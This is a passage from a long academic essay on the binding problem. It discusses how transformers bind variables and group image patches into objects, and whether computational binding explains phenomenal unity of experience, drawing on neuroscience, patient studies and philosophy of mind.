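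But the model still used its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a program with two or more steps, the model copied the number straight to the final position in an early layer, and it overrode this only when the number was wrong. A model can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy by partly following the assignments and partly guessing well. In chains of four steps, the researchers also couldn't trace the number past the second assignment, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

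Even so, the model clearly learned much more than the shortcut that had left it at 56 per cent. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to handle items that change roles without a built-in component for storing variables, at least with 26 variable names and chains of up to four steps. It doesn't show that the model could follow a fifth step, or that a model trained on ordinary text uses the same method to work out who gave the book to whom.

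### Feldman's problem for neuroscience

Feldman treats variable binding as separate from feature binding partly because, he says, all animals that see have to bind features, while variable binding arises mainly in language and other symbolic thought. In his 2013 review, he used the sentence "my granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant" to show why variable binding is difficult. Someone who hears it can immediately reason about Sonnet, even if they have never heard the name before. Feldman concluded that the brain can't rely on existing connections to bind the words, because no connection between Sonnet and brilliance could have existed in advance. He thought a temporary label, such as synchronized firing, was more promising.

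His main example was Shruti, a model in which the cells for John fire in synchrony with those for the giver, and the cells for Mary with those for the recipient. Van der Velde and de Kamps reply that Shruti doesn't solve the problem of new sentences. It can infer that Mary owns the book only because the synchronized cells activate another unit that already represents the whole fact that John gives Mary a book. "Mary gives John a book" needs another such unit with its own connections, and no such unit would exist for Sonnet.

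They also object that synchrony is useful only if something in the brain can detect it, as we saw with the red square and the blue circle. A scientist may observe that two groups of cells fire together even when no other part of the brain registers it.

Van der Velde and de Kamps propose that existing connections can bind new items if the brain is a "small-world" network, in which short routes link almost any two cells. They illustrate this with models that bind words into sentences. The models show how a brain might bind variables, but not that it does so.

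Transformers have since removed one reason for thinking that fixed connections are too rigid. A trained model's weights stay the same when it processes a sentence about Sonnet, but it computes new attention between the words and so binds them without a connection reserved for that fact. If Feng and Steinhardt are right about binding identifiers, it also uses temporary labels. Labels and existing connections therefore seem compatible, since a transformer uses its existing connections to process the labels. This supports both van der Velde and de Kamps's view that connections are needed and Feldman's idea that a label can make new combinations possible.

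Feldman (2024), in *Evolution, perception, and the mind*, calls transformers a major breakthrough but sees "no satisfactory solution" to the binding problem in language. He says transformers essentially learn representations for every combination in a huge body of text. This claim is hard to reconcile with binding identifiers that work for both fruits and capital cities, or with a model that gives correct answers for thousands of programs it was never trained on. These results suggest that networks learn something reusable, even if they don't apply it everywhere.

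Solving Feldman's problem also requires more than assigning roles. His new example is "He gave it to her before", in which he counts all six words as variables whose meaning depends on context. A system could assign "he" the role of giver and "her" the role of recipient without determining which people the words refer to.

The question remains open for the brain. The success of transformers is no evidence that brains bind variables in the same way. Kazanina and Poeppel argue in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* that neuroscience has already found the key ingredients for symbolic thought. If they are right, the case against a neural account is weaker than critics have claimed, but researchers would still have to show that brains combine these ingredients to keep track of who gave what to whom.

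### Structure within thoughts and between them

A system that distinguishes Ann's gift to Bob from Bob's gift to Ann represents the roles of giver, recipient and gift in a single event, not just a collection of people and objects. This is the same kind of representational integration that joins objects into scenes, and feature binding alone doesn't provide it. A system could represent the colour of Ann's coat and the title of the book without representing who received the book.

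Variable binding also lets a system connect one thought with another. If Ann gave Bob the book, and Bob later gave Carol everything he owned, then Carol received the book. To infer this, a system has to recognise that the recipient in the first thought is the giver in the second. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained similarly combines several assignments when it follows z to q and q to b. But it learned to do this for the variable in the question, and it could answer perfectly without connecting the irrelevant assignments. A model could answer every question that Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked about a list of 20 by using one clause at a time.

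Correct binding also does not ensure that thoughts are consistent. Suppose a system stores both "Ann gave Bob the book this morning" and "Ann has owned the book all day". It answers "Bob" when asked who received the book and "Ann" when asked who has owned it all day. Both answers assign the roles as the stored sentences do. To discover the conflict, the system would have to apply the rule that recipients become owners, conclude that Bob has owned the book since this morning, and compare this with what it has stored about Ann. Variable binding makes these steps possible but does not ensure that the system takes them.

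## Part-whole binding and binding into a scene

Objects have an internal structure. To see a butterfly, in Revonsuo's example, a person has to represent its wings and body as belonging to one thing and as arranged in a certain way. Treisman called this part binding.

Parts differ from features in that they have features themselves. A butterfly's wing has a colour and a shape, so a system has to bind features to each part as well as binding the parts together. Parts also stand in spatial relations to each other. The wings are on either side of the body, whereas the redness of a square isn't beside its squareness. And parts can have parts. A pupil is part of an eye and the eye is part of a face, so the pupil is part of the face. A part's colour doesn't carry over to the whole in this way, since a face with green eyes isn't a green face.

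### A face with its parts rearranged

Suppose one drawing shows a face with green eyes above a small nose and a red mouth. A second drawing has the same parts, with the same colours, shapes and sizes, but the mouth is at the top and the eyes are at the bottom. A system that correctly bound each part's colour, shape and size together, but did nothing else, would represent the two drawings identically.

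Unlike the confusion of colours and shapes, this problem arises even when only one object is in view, because the parts of a single face can be arranged in many ways.

The system has to represent where the parts are relative to each other, or to the whole. Recording each part's position on the page isn't quite enough. Suppose the eyes, nose and mouth are at heights 3, 2 and 1. If someone moves the whole face up the page, the heights become 6, 5 and 4, but it is still the same face because the eyes are still one unit above the nose and the nose one unit above the mouth. In the rearranged face the heights are 1, 2 and 3, which reverses both relations.

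*Formalizing the Binding Problem* defines an object as a set of features and allows objects at one level to serve as features at the next, so a face could be the set {eyes, nose, mouth}. This definition leaves out how the parts are arranged, so a face with its parts rearranged would be the same set. Adding "eyes above nose" to the features would distinguish the two faces, but this assumes that something has already worked out the arrangement.

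When two faces are in view, a system also has to represent which mouth goes with which eyes. Part binding therefore requires representing both which parts belong to the same object and how those parts are arranged, and a system could get one right and the other wrong.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested whether networks are sensitive to how the parts of an image are arranged. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A model got credit for a pair only if it recognised both animals. Guessing among the nine kinds of animal would succeed on about one pair in 81.

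The 86 models varied widely in how many anagram pairs they solved. Two vision transformers with the same basic architecture both classified about 75 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. But the one trained on labelled photographs solved only 24 per cent of the anagram pairs, while SigLIP, which learned from images and text, solved 78 per cent. BagNets, which can use only small fragments of an image, solved between 1 and 6 per cent, although the best of them classified 61 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Models can evidently often recognise a photograph from a loose collection of fragments, so good recognition is weak evidence of part binding.

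Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, which normally solved 61 per cent of the pairs. The score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant ones. The model therefore seems to recognise the animals by relating distant regions of the image, not just by matching the edges where two pieces meet.

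This doesn't show that the model represents parts as parts. The square pieces needn't correspond to ears or legs, and Doshi and colleagues say that their test doesn't directly examine how models build wholes from parts. In the final layers of one of the best models, the representations of two images made from the same pieces were no more alike than those of images made from different pieces. Their similarity depended on which animals the images showed. Such a representation identifies the whole but retains little about its pieces, whereas part binding requires a system to represent the whole and its parts together.

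### Capsules and GLOM

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton tried to build part-whole structure into networks as a tree, in which a whole branches into its parts and the parts branch into theirs. In the capsule networks he described with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017, a capsule is a group of units whose joint output indicates whether something is present and what properties it has, such as position and orientation. Each part's capsule predicts the properties of the whole that the part might belong to. An eye and a mouth in their usual places predict the same face, so the face's capsule becomes active. In the rearranged drawing, their predictions conflict.

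In 2021 Hinton described an imaginary system called GLOM. It would keep several vectors for every location in an image, one for each level of the part-whole tree. A location on an eye and a location on the mouth would have different vectors at the level of parts but the same vector at the level of the face. Locations with matching vectors at a given level would form an island, and the nesting of smaller islands inside larger ones would represent the tree.

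Neither design replaced the ordinary transformer. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* lists capsule networks among the architectures that may learn features less well, possibly because their built-in binding doesn't scale. Slot Attention, introduced in 2020, gives a network a small number of slots that compete for parts of the image. It forms separate groups but not trees, and researchers have found it hard to scale up too. Some have therefore asked whether ordinary vision transformers learn to group patches without a built-in mechanism for it.

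### Which patches vision transformers group together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to predict whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. The probe computes a score, *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*, from the patches' vectors *x* and *y*, where *W* is a grid of learned weights and *b* is a learned number. A high score means "same object". Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

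The probe was 90.2 per cent accurate on DINOv2-Large, 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and 76.3 per cent on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. Since all these models are transformers, the grouping seems to depend on training and not just on architecture. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, also locate information about objects in the interactions between patches, and say that the summary token dilutes it.

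To test whether DINOv2 distinguishes individual objects or only kinds of object, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In middle layers it separated the individual objects, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Information about the patches' positions also faded in later layers, which would explain the change, because only position distinguishes two identical cars.

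Li and colleagues also tested whether the grouping information helps to separate objects. They isolated the component of each vector that the probe uses, shuffled it among the patches, and trained a small network to outline individual objects from the result. The average overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they instead gave every patch of an object the same average component, the overlap rose to 37.0 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the grouping information helps. But they assume that the probe isolates grouping from other features, and if it doesn't, the shuffling may also have destroyed other useful information.

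The average accuracy also hides a weakness. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, breaks down the performance of a similar probe by the size of the object and the distance between the patches. On pairs of patches from the same object, the probe was right 97.5 per cent of the time for the smallest objects but only 61.6 per cent for the largest. The main reason is distance. The probability *P* that the probe groups two patches of one object falls with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

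*P* = *ae*^(−*d*/λ) + *c*.

Here *a* is the total decline, λ determines how far the grouping extends, and *c* is the level at which the decline stops. For DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43 on one set of photographs. With these values, about five-sixths of the decline occurs within ten patches. The exact value of λ varied with the method, but the decline appeared with every type of probe.

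A network could still assemble a large object from links between nearby patches, as the segmenter with numbered pixels did by passing the lowest number from neighbour to neighbour. The probe shows only that the links exist, not that the network follows them from one end of an object to the other.

In the preprint's test of parts and wholes, the probe grouped a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with a patch on the mug as often as it grouped two patches within the mug. So the model apparently doesn't treat the handle as a separate object, but this doesn't show that it represents the handle as *part* of the mug. Belonging to the same object is symmetric, while being part of something isn't, since the mug isn't part of its handle. These probes give the same answer whichever patch comes first, so they couldn't detect a part-whole relation even if the activations contained it. They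 also learned from examples labelled by object, which would teach them to ignore the boundary between a handle and the rest of a mug. The experiments are evidence that the models represent flat groups, but they leave open whether the models also represent parts nested within wholes.

### Continuity

Tartaglini and Lepori investigated how vision transformers group patches, focusing on the Gestalt principle of continuity, which says that pieces forming a smooth line probably belong to the same thing. Each image contained two blobs, and a probe had to classify whether two patches came from the same one. The blobs were identical in colour and shape, so similarity was little help, and they were close together, so proximity was an imperfect guide.

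They trained the probes on intact blobs, then tested them on new intact blobs and on two scrambled versions. In one version they rotated each patch in place, and in the other they shuffled each blob's patches among the positions it occupied. Both versions break up the outline but keep the contents of the patches. They repeated the experiment with thin open curves. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the table gives the better of the two scrambled results.

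| Model | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs | Intact curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Trained on labelled photographs | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

In all seven models tested, scrambling lowered the probes' scores by 6 to 12 percentage points on the blobs and 9 to 17 on the curves. Continuity therefore seems to contribute to the grouping, but the probes did well without it, so the models must also use other cues. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probes were not trained on scrambled images.

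MAE did as well as DINOv2 here but much worse in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The two experiments used different sizes of MAE, and plain blobs are much simpler than photographs. A model that groups patches poorly in one setting may therefore group them well in another.

Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's outline out of line with its neighbours and measured the attention from those neighbours to the patch. For some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attention peaked when the outline was unbroken. It was much weaker when they rotated the patch in place, which kept its contents but broke the line. Heads that scored highly on blobs also tended to do so on curves and on photographs of objects.

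Finally, they disabled the five most sensitive heads before the layer they were probing by replacing each head's output with its average. In every model, this reduced accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones for at least one probed layer. The effect was often more selective than that of disabling five randomly chosen heads. But the main comparison used the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which makes a selective effect easier to find, and Tartaglini and Lepori call the results "somewhat preliminary". The heads probably help to group patches, but it is unclear how much they matter in photographs, where many other cues are available.

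Continuity might help with large objects, because a chain of neighbouring patches can run all the way round an outline. But it would only group the patches. If a mug's outline runs smoothly from the body into the handle, it doesn't show where one part ends and the other begins.

### From objects to a scene

A system that has assembled each object still has to place the objects in one space. This is location binding, which Revonsuo describes as awareness of where an object is relative to one's own body and other objects. It can fail even when part binding succeeds, as in a patient with Balint's syndrome who recognises a butterfly but can't point to it.

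Event binding, which Revonsuo also calls serial binding, represents an object as the same one while it moves and changes. Suppose two identical squares appear side by side in one frame of a film and in the same two places in a later frame. They may have stayed still or exchanged places. A system could bind every colour, shape and location correctly within each frame and still not determine which happened. Revonsuo notes that this kind of binding often fails in dreams, where people can suddenly change identity.

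Psychologists have proposed that people keep an "object file" for each object they track. *Feature-Specific Encoding Flexibility in Visual Working Memory* describes these files as representations that track entities using information about space and time. The "event files" in *The Control of Event-File Management* instead bind the features of an event that someone experiences, and they needn't follow one object through time.

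Location binding provides the spatial unity of a scene at a given moment. Event binding matters because people often look at one thing after another. Someone who looks at a car and then at a tree can relate the two only by keeping track of the car while looking away. The experiments on vision transformers used still images, so they provide no evidence about this ability. They do provide evidence about location binding, but the result depends on the layer. DINOv2's later layers contain less information about position than its earlier ones, so a process that used only the later layers might recognise three red cars without being able to locate each one exactly.

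A correct part-whole tree for every object still wouldn't be enough to represent the scene. Suppose a cup and a spoon lie in a row. In the cup's tree, the handle is one unit to the right of the cup's centre. In the spoon's tree, the bowl is two units to the left of the spoon's centre. The table below gives positions along the row, with negative numbers to the left of the cup.

| | Spoon on the right | Spoon on the left |
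|---|---|---|
| Handle, relative to the cup's centre | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl, relative to the spoon's centre | −2 | −2 |
| Position of the cup's centre | 0 | 0 |
| Position of the spoon's centre | 10 | −10 |
| Position of the spoon's bowl | 8 | −12 |
| Does the cup's handle point towards the spoon? | Yes | No |

The trees contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both scenes. A system with only these trees could describe the cup and the spoon perfectly but couldn't determine whether the handle points towards the spoon. To do that, it also needs the positions of both objects in a shared space.

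A tree that treated the table and everything on it as one larger whole would represent the scene if it specified where the cup and spoon are relative to each other. Location binding supplies that information, which the separate trees didn't contain. Listing the cup and spoon as parts of the same whole wouldn't be enough, because they are parts of it in both scenes.

Binding objects into a scene also requires more flexibility than binding parts into most objects. The parts of a wolf have roughly the same arrangement in every wolf, so a network can learn that arrangement from examples and use it to tell a wolf from the same parts rearranged. A spoon can be almost anywhere in relation to a cup. A network could therefore recognise every wolf and still have no general way of representing that one thing is to the left of another.

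A representation can also relate objects to one another without relating the parts of each object. A seating plan for a dinner, for example, shows who sits next to whom but not how the parts of anyone's face are arranged.

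## Computational binding and phenomenal binding

Someone who looks at a red square can report a red square, and usually also has an experience in which the redness and the squareness belong to one thing. Bayne and Chalmers argue that these facts pose two binding problems. The problem of computational binding, which they call "a sort of engineering problem", is to explain how a system brings separate pieces of information together so that it can use them jointly in report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. The problem of phenomenal binding is to explain how we come to experience the pieces as belonging to the same object.

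They cite Revonsuo as observing that there are two problems, but he divides them differently. He uses *stimulus-related binding* for any brain process, conscious or not, that represents the unity of an object in the world. He uses *consciousness-related binding* for the construction of a unified percept, whether or not there is a unified object to perceive. People dream of whole objects and characters with nothing in front of their eyes, so consciousness-related binding can occur without the stimulus-related kind. In ordinary waking perception, the same process may count as both.

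Stimulus-related binding also differs from computational binding. A brain could register that a colour and a shape belong to one object without making that fact available for report. The table compares the three notions in four cases, the last of which is imaginary.

| Case | Stimulus-related binding | Computational binding | Phenomenal binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees a red square | Yes | Yes | Yes |
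| A person dreams of a red square | No | Partly | Yes |
| A person's brain registers a red square that the person doesn't notice | Yes | No | Presumably not |
| A zombie looks at a red square | Yes | Yes | No |

### The argument for a separate problem

The case that Bayne and Chalmers make for two problems has three steps:

1. A theory explains computational binding once it explains how contents become jointly available for report, reasoning and control.
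2. Contents can be jointly available without anyone experiencing them together.
3. A theory can therefore explain computational binding and leave phenomenal binding unexplained.

Step 1 is true by definition, so the argument depends on step 2. To support it, Bayne and Chalmers appeal to the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. It seems possible to imagine a zombie, which has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. It also seems possible to find out exactly what information is available to another being without finding out what it is like to be that being. They conclude that the access and phenomenal versions of objectual unity are "at least conceptually distinct".

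But a conceptual distinction alone doesn't establish step 3. People could distinguish water from H₂O in thought before chemists discovered that they are the same. Now that we know this, nobody needs a further theory of why a glass of H₂O also contains water. Likewise, if joint experience turned out to be a certain kind of joint availability, explaining that availability would also explain the experience. The argument shows only that an account of joint availability is incomplete until someone establishes such a connection, and nobody has yet established one that most researchers accept.

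The argument also conflates two questions. According to Bayne and Chalmers, someone who had explained joint availability might still not have explained why anyone experiences the information. That question arises even for a plain red wall, where there is nothing to bind. The binding question is why someone who experiences redness and squareness experiences them *together*.

For a single object, the question about binding may add little to the question of why a state is conscious. Suppose a conscious state represents one thing as both red and square. It is hard to say what that state could be like, other than seeing a red square. Feature binding would then explain why the experience is of one object, leaving only the question of why the state is conscious at all. This assumes that the content of a conscious state determines what it is like to be in it, which some philosophers deny. The argument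 also doesn't cover a twinge in the knee and a thought about lunch. These aren't features of one object, so we could know why each is conscious and still not know why they occur in one experience.

Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible, though not certain, that all of a subject's simultaneous experiences are necessarily unified. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously the possibility that consciousness is only partially unified. Someone might experience a twinge together with the sight of a table, and a thought about lunch together with the sight of the table, but not the twinge together with the thought. Bayne and Chalmers suspect this is incoherent. If they are right, the twinge and the thought occur together because one subject has both. But we would then need to know what makes them the experiences of one subject, and computational binding doesn't obviously explain that.

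### Binding without awareness

If brains bind features that nobody experiences, binding alone can't make an experience unified. Revonsuo's main example is an anaesthetised animal whose visual cells fire synchronously in response to an object. He takes the animal to be totally unconscious, and concludes that this synchrony can't directly correspond to a unified experience. This is a good argument against identifying experience with synchronised firing. It is weaker as an example of unconscious binding, because synchrony binds nothing unless another part of the brain uses it. The animal also can't tell us whether the anaesthetic removed all experience.

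Human experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review a 2015 experiment by Keizer and colleagues. Participants saw two striped patches, one after the other, and responded only to the orientation of the second. Suppose the first patch is vertical, the second is horizontal, and both are on the left. If the brain has bound "vertical" to "left", the repeated location should bring back the old orientation, which conflicts with the new one and slows the response. There should be no conflict when both features repeat or both change. The binding cost is therefore the average response time when exactly one feature repeats, minus the average when both or neither do.

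In one condition, a mask made the first patch undetectable. The researchers adjusted the mask for each participant until detection fell to chance, tested visibility again after the task, and excluded anyone who could still reliably detect the patch. The binding effect was 5.8 milliseconds with this mask and 8.6 milliseconds with an ineffective one. Both effects were statistically significant in one-sided tests, and they did not differ significantly.

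This suggests that the brain can link an orientation to a location without awareness, but the evidence isn't strong. The main analysis left out participants who did poorly at the task. In a more inclusive analysis, the binding effect remained overall but was no longer significant in either masking condition alone. The failure to find a difference between the conditions also doesn't show that awareness makes none, since the binding effect was a third smaller with the effective mask. The first display contained only one patch, so the brain never had to sort features between two objects.

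A study of a patient known as GY comes closer to the case of the red square and the blue circle, although Thorat and Chopra discuss it for what it shows about confidence. GY has extensive damage to his left visual cortex. He reports seeing very little in the right half of his visual field, yet he can often answer correctly about things there. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues showed him a vertical and a horizontal grating, one above the other, and he had to judge which was on top. Both possible arrangements contain the same two orientations and the same two positions, so he could succeed only by linking an orientation to a position.

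In his blind field, GY was right 79 per cent of the time, although in separate blocks he reported seeing the gratings on only 3 per cent of trials. In his normal field, where the researchers made the gratings much fainter, he was right 76 per cent of the time and reported seeing them on 43 per cent of trials. If the two arrangements were equally common and he erred equally often on each, his answers contained about 0.26 bits of binding information in the blind field and 0.21 bits in the normal field, out of a possible 1. He therefore had about as much binding information in the blind field, where he reported almost no experience, as in the normal field. But he is only one patient, and he might have been reluctant to describe a faint or strange experience as seeing.

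*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* reports that patients with cortical blindness, Balint's syndrome or unilateral neglect (a failure to notice things on one side) may combine lines and angles into shapes, integrate parts into wholes, and group elements by proximity or similarity without being aware of the stimulus. According to the article, binding may still play a role in conscious perception, because there are several kinds of feature binding, and some might occur without awareness while others require it.

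These cases all show stimulus-related binding without reported experience. They give less support to step 2 of the argument, which requires contents to be available for report, reasoning and control without experience. Keizer's participants couldn't report the masked patch. GY could answer questions about gratings he said he didn't see, and could bet money on his answers, but his bets correlated less with accuracy in the blind field (0.30) than in the normal field (0.52). Where experience is missing in these cases, some access seems to be missing too. The imaginary zombie remains the only example of complete access without experience.

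### Revonsuo's stereogram experiment

Revonsuo recommends looking for the neural basis of consciousness-related binding in cases where people see a unity that the stimulus lacks. His stereogram experiment with eight people used such a case. Synchrony at around 40 cycles per second rose in the half-second before they pressed a button to report the three-dimensional shape, but was not detectably higher while they kept looking at the shape.

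The rise was relative to a control image that never produced a shape, and it occurred at the back of the head and on the right side. At lower frequencies, the researchers found no brief rise and no difference between steady views of the dots and of the shape.

Revonsuo argues that steadily seeing the dots and steadily seeing the shape are radically different experiences, so whatever directly underlies them must also differ. He found no such difference in synchrony, so he denies that synchrony sustains the percept.

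With only eight people, however, the failure to find a difference is only weak evidence that there is none. If the researchers used a standard paired test at the 5 per cent level, they would detect a true average difference half as large as its standard deviation across people less than a quarter of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true average difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations.

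The brief rise is better evidence because the researchers did detect it, but its meaning is uncertain. People take a few tenths of a second to press a button after seeing something, so the rise may have occurred when the shape appeared, not before. It might also reflect people recognizing the shape they were waiting for. Revonsuo raises a similar worry about earlier experiments with illusory triangles, in which the brain's response might have come from detecting a target rather than from binding.

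A larger experiment could resolve these doubts, but it wouldn't separate the two binding problems. When people fused the dots, they became able to report the shape and also began to experience it. Computational and phenomenal binding changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them a difference in brain activity reflects.

### When binding fails

Neurological patients provide the opposite test, which is whether experience stays unified when binding fails. The table lists four disorders in which different kinds of binding fail.

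| Disorder | What fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Apperceptive agnosia | Grouping visual elements into solid forms and surfaces | Sensations such as colour and texture |
| Integrative agnosia | Assembling the parts of an object | Perception of the parts |
| Prosopagnosia, in some cases | Assembling a face | Perception of the eyes, nose and mouth |
| Balint's syndrome | Placing objects in a shared space | Recognition of single objects |

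Revonsuo says that people with apperceptive agnosia can be so helpless that they appear blind. They may infer what an object is from its colour or texture, but they don't seem to see it as a solid form. People with integrative agnosia perceive more, and some can copy a drawing accurately, line by line, without recognising what it shows.

None of these failures obviously divides a person's experience. The patient who said that the parts of a face "don't add up", for example, presumably had to be aware of them together to notice the failure. This fits Bayne's suspicion that phenomenal unity survives when representational integration breaks down. In *The Phenomenal Field* he examines schizophrenia, hypnosis, the split-brain syndrome and several other conditions, and concludes that they don't refute the claim that a human being has only one stream of consciousness at a time.

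The evidence for unified consciousness in agnosia comes from patients' reports about several things at once, which primarily show joint access. If joint access doesn't entail joint experience, these reports don't prove joint experience. It is still reasonable to believe these patients when they say they see several features together, as we would believe anyone else.

Balint's syndrome raises a different difficulty, because it involves a loss of content but not necessarily a loss of unity. According to Revonsuo, patients' experienced space seems to collapse to the space within the object they are attending to. Someone who sees a butterfly but not the flower beneath it has no experience of the flower, so there is no second experience that could be separate from that of the butterfly. Similarly, brain damage can remove all colour from a person's visual world without dividing what remains.

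A counterexample to phenomenal unity would be someone who experiences both the butterfly and the flower but doesn't experience them together. This would be hard to establish from a report, since a person who reports both has brought them together at least in the report.

Wanja Wiese, in *Experienced Wholeness*, connects phenomenal unity much more closely to what a system represents. He explains it through represented regularities, drawing on examples from hearing and vision and on the Gestalt principles of grouping. For instance, if a butterfly's wings and body move together, representing that regularity could help make them parts of one experienced whole. Feature binding belongs to a hierarchy of such wholes. On this kind of account, phenomenal unity depends on integration, so a severe enough loss of integration should damage it.

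Agnosia doesn't refute this view, because many regularities remain. The eyes, nose and mouth still appear in stable places, and they move together when the head turns. The twinge in the knee and the thought about lunch are harder for the view to explain. A defender might say they are connected because both depend on the state of the same body. But if a regularity this general is enough, almost any two of a person's experiences will count as unified, and the view no longer predicts that unity fails when integration does. If the regularity has to be more specific, the defender may have to deny that the twinge and the thought are unified at all.

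Part of this disagreement may be about the word "unity". Bayne and Chalmers set aside what they call gestalt unity, in which a special relation between two experiences transforms them and produces new content. An account based on represented regularities may explain that relation well but not how someone can experience two unrelated things at once.

Bayne also objects to building unity from smaller experiences. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, a later chapter of his book, he complains that few theories of consciousness take account of its unity. He argues that if consciousness is necessarily unified, a theory should begin with a subject's overall conscious state rather than with fine-grained experiences, such as one of redness and one of squareness. Asking what joins these two experiences would then be misleading, because they never existed separately. The brain might still have to bind *information*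 about colour and shape before anyone experiences either.

### Whether there is anything left to explain

The philosopher James Garson argues that the puzzle about phenomenal binding rests on a confusion, and that only functional binding needs an explanation. Functional binding links instances to types, such as a particular object to the type "red". His general solution is that the brain arranges the information along different dimensions, so keeping it in separate maps helps. For example, if one map records where things are red and another where they are square, a shared position can link the two. Garson concludes that the unity of perception gives us no reason to look for a special mechanism that reunites the contents of different maps.

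He is right that a unified experience doesn't require a single meeting place in the brain, any more than an experience of a square requires a square arrangement of cells. *How we get there from here*, which also tries to dissolve the binding problem, identifies a similar assumption, that our experiences must resemble the computational states behind them. Without that assumption, scattered processing in the brain is no reason to expect scattered experience.

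But this doesn't answer every question about phenomenal binding. Suppose Ann sees only a red blur and Bob sees only a colourless square, both at the centre of their visual fields. Nobody experiences a red square, even though a map in Ann's brain and another in Bob's record matching positions. When both maps are in one person's brain, that person does. Some difference between the two cases must explain this, and the fact that the maps needn't meet in one place doesn't identify it. Garson could say that two maps in one brain jointly guide one person's reports and actions, whereas Ann's and Bob's do not. That may be correct, but it is a functional theory of phenomenal binding, so by offering it Garson would concede that there was something to explain.

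Other researchers doubt the computational problem instead. In *Beyond binding from modular to natural vision* (2025), Scholte and de Haan argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of thinking of the visual cortex as a collection of separate modules. On their view, the cortex represents patterns of information that naturally occur together. Derek Arnold replies in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* that they overlook key evidence, and that artificial networks don't face the same constraints as biological systems. Even if Scholte and de Haan are right that the brain doesn't need to reunite colour and shape, we could still ask why anyone experiences them together.

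Functionalists reject step 2 of the argument for a separate problem. Thorat and Chopra adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis. On this view, a system with the right functional organisation has the relevant conscious states. If functionalism is correct, zombies are impossible even though we seem able to imagine them, and the right kind of joint use guarantees joint experience.

This reply is coherent, but functionalists still have to specify the right kind of joint use. Keizer's experiment suggests that simple binding isn't enough. Joint availability for report may be too demanding, because Sperling's participants plausibly saw a whole grid of letters but couldn't report all of them. Functionalists could deny that they saw the whole grid, or look for a function that requires more than simple binding but less than joint availability for report.

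The studies that Thorat and Chopra review suggest that one candidate is the control of attention, which they find has the clearest link to awareness. In a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, people had to identify digits in a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. Performance dropped sharply when 5 per cent of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell what the direction was. When 20 per cent did, the motion was much stronger but no longer caused a measurable drop. People apparently found it easier to suppress a distraction they could perceive.

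A functionalist might therefore propose that a person experiences two things together when the same attention system can regulate both. The twinge and the thought about lunch could qualify, because they can compete for attention even though they have no object in common. But the experiment tested control over a single distraction, not whether people experienced the dots and letters together. Thorat and Chopra say that such associations constrain a theory of consciousness without explaining it.

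They also want a theory to explain why people find consciousness puzzling, for instance why experience seems private or irreducible to information processing. If functionalists could explain why we feel that joint use leaves something out, they would weaken the main reason for accepting step 2. Their opponents would answer that explaining this feeling doesn't explain the experience. The dispute is then about consciousness in general, and further evidence about how brains pair colours with shapes is unlikely to settle it.

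### Feedforward networks

Revonsuo wrote in 1999 that simulations of binding in neural networks give us no reason to believe that phenomenal consciousness is involved. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, looks for a stronger conclusion, that some networks *couldn't* have unified experiences. He wants engineers to build AI systems to which theories of consciousness don't apply. One of his strategies is to identify the minimum requirement for a basic feature of experience, such as its unity, and then build systems that don't meet it.

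Hoel suggests that purely feedforward networks, in which information never returns to an earlier stage, may "have difficulty supporting phenomenal binding". He cites an unpublished manuscript that he is preparing with Anthony Aguirre. He accepts that such networks combine information but says that phenomenal binding is different. Citing a 2026 paper by Chris Percy and Gautam Agarwal, he also says it is "known" that combining information doesn't explain phenomenal binding. Functionalists would dispute that. One path for research, Hoel says, is to demonstrate that no feedforward network could meet the minimal conditions for phenomenal binding. He doesn't claim to have done this.

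Such a demonstration would first need to state the minimal conditions. These can't simply include loops, because whether loops are necessary is the point at issue. Requiring the ability to pair features would not exclude feedforward networks. DINOv2 processes an image in a single forward pass, and its spatial tokens still contained 92 per cent of the binding information in crowded scenes of coloured shapes.

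In fact, no condition on behaviour alone could exclude them. Suppose a network with a loop computes each new state from its current input and its previous state:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁).

After three steps, its state is

*h*₃ = *f*(*x*₃, *f*(*x*₂, *f*(*x*₁, *h*₀))).

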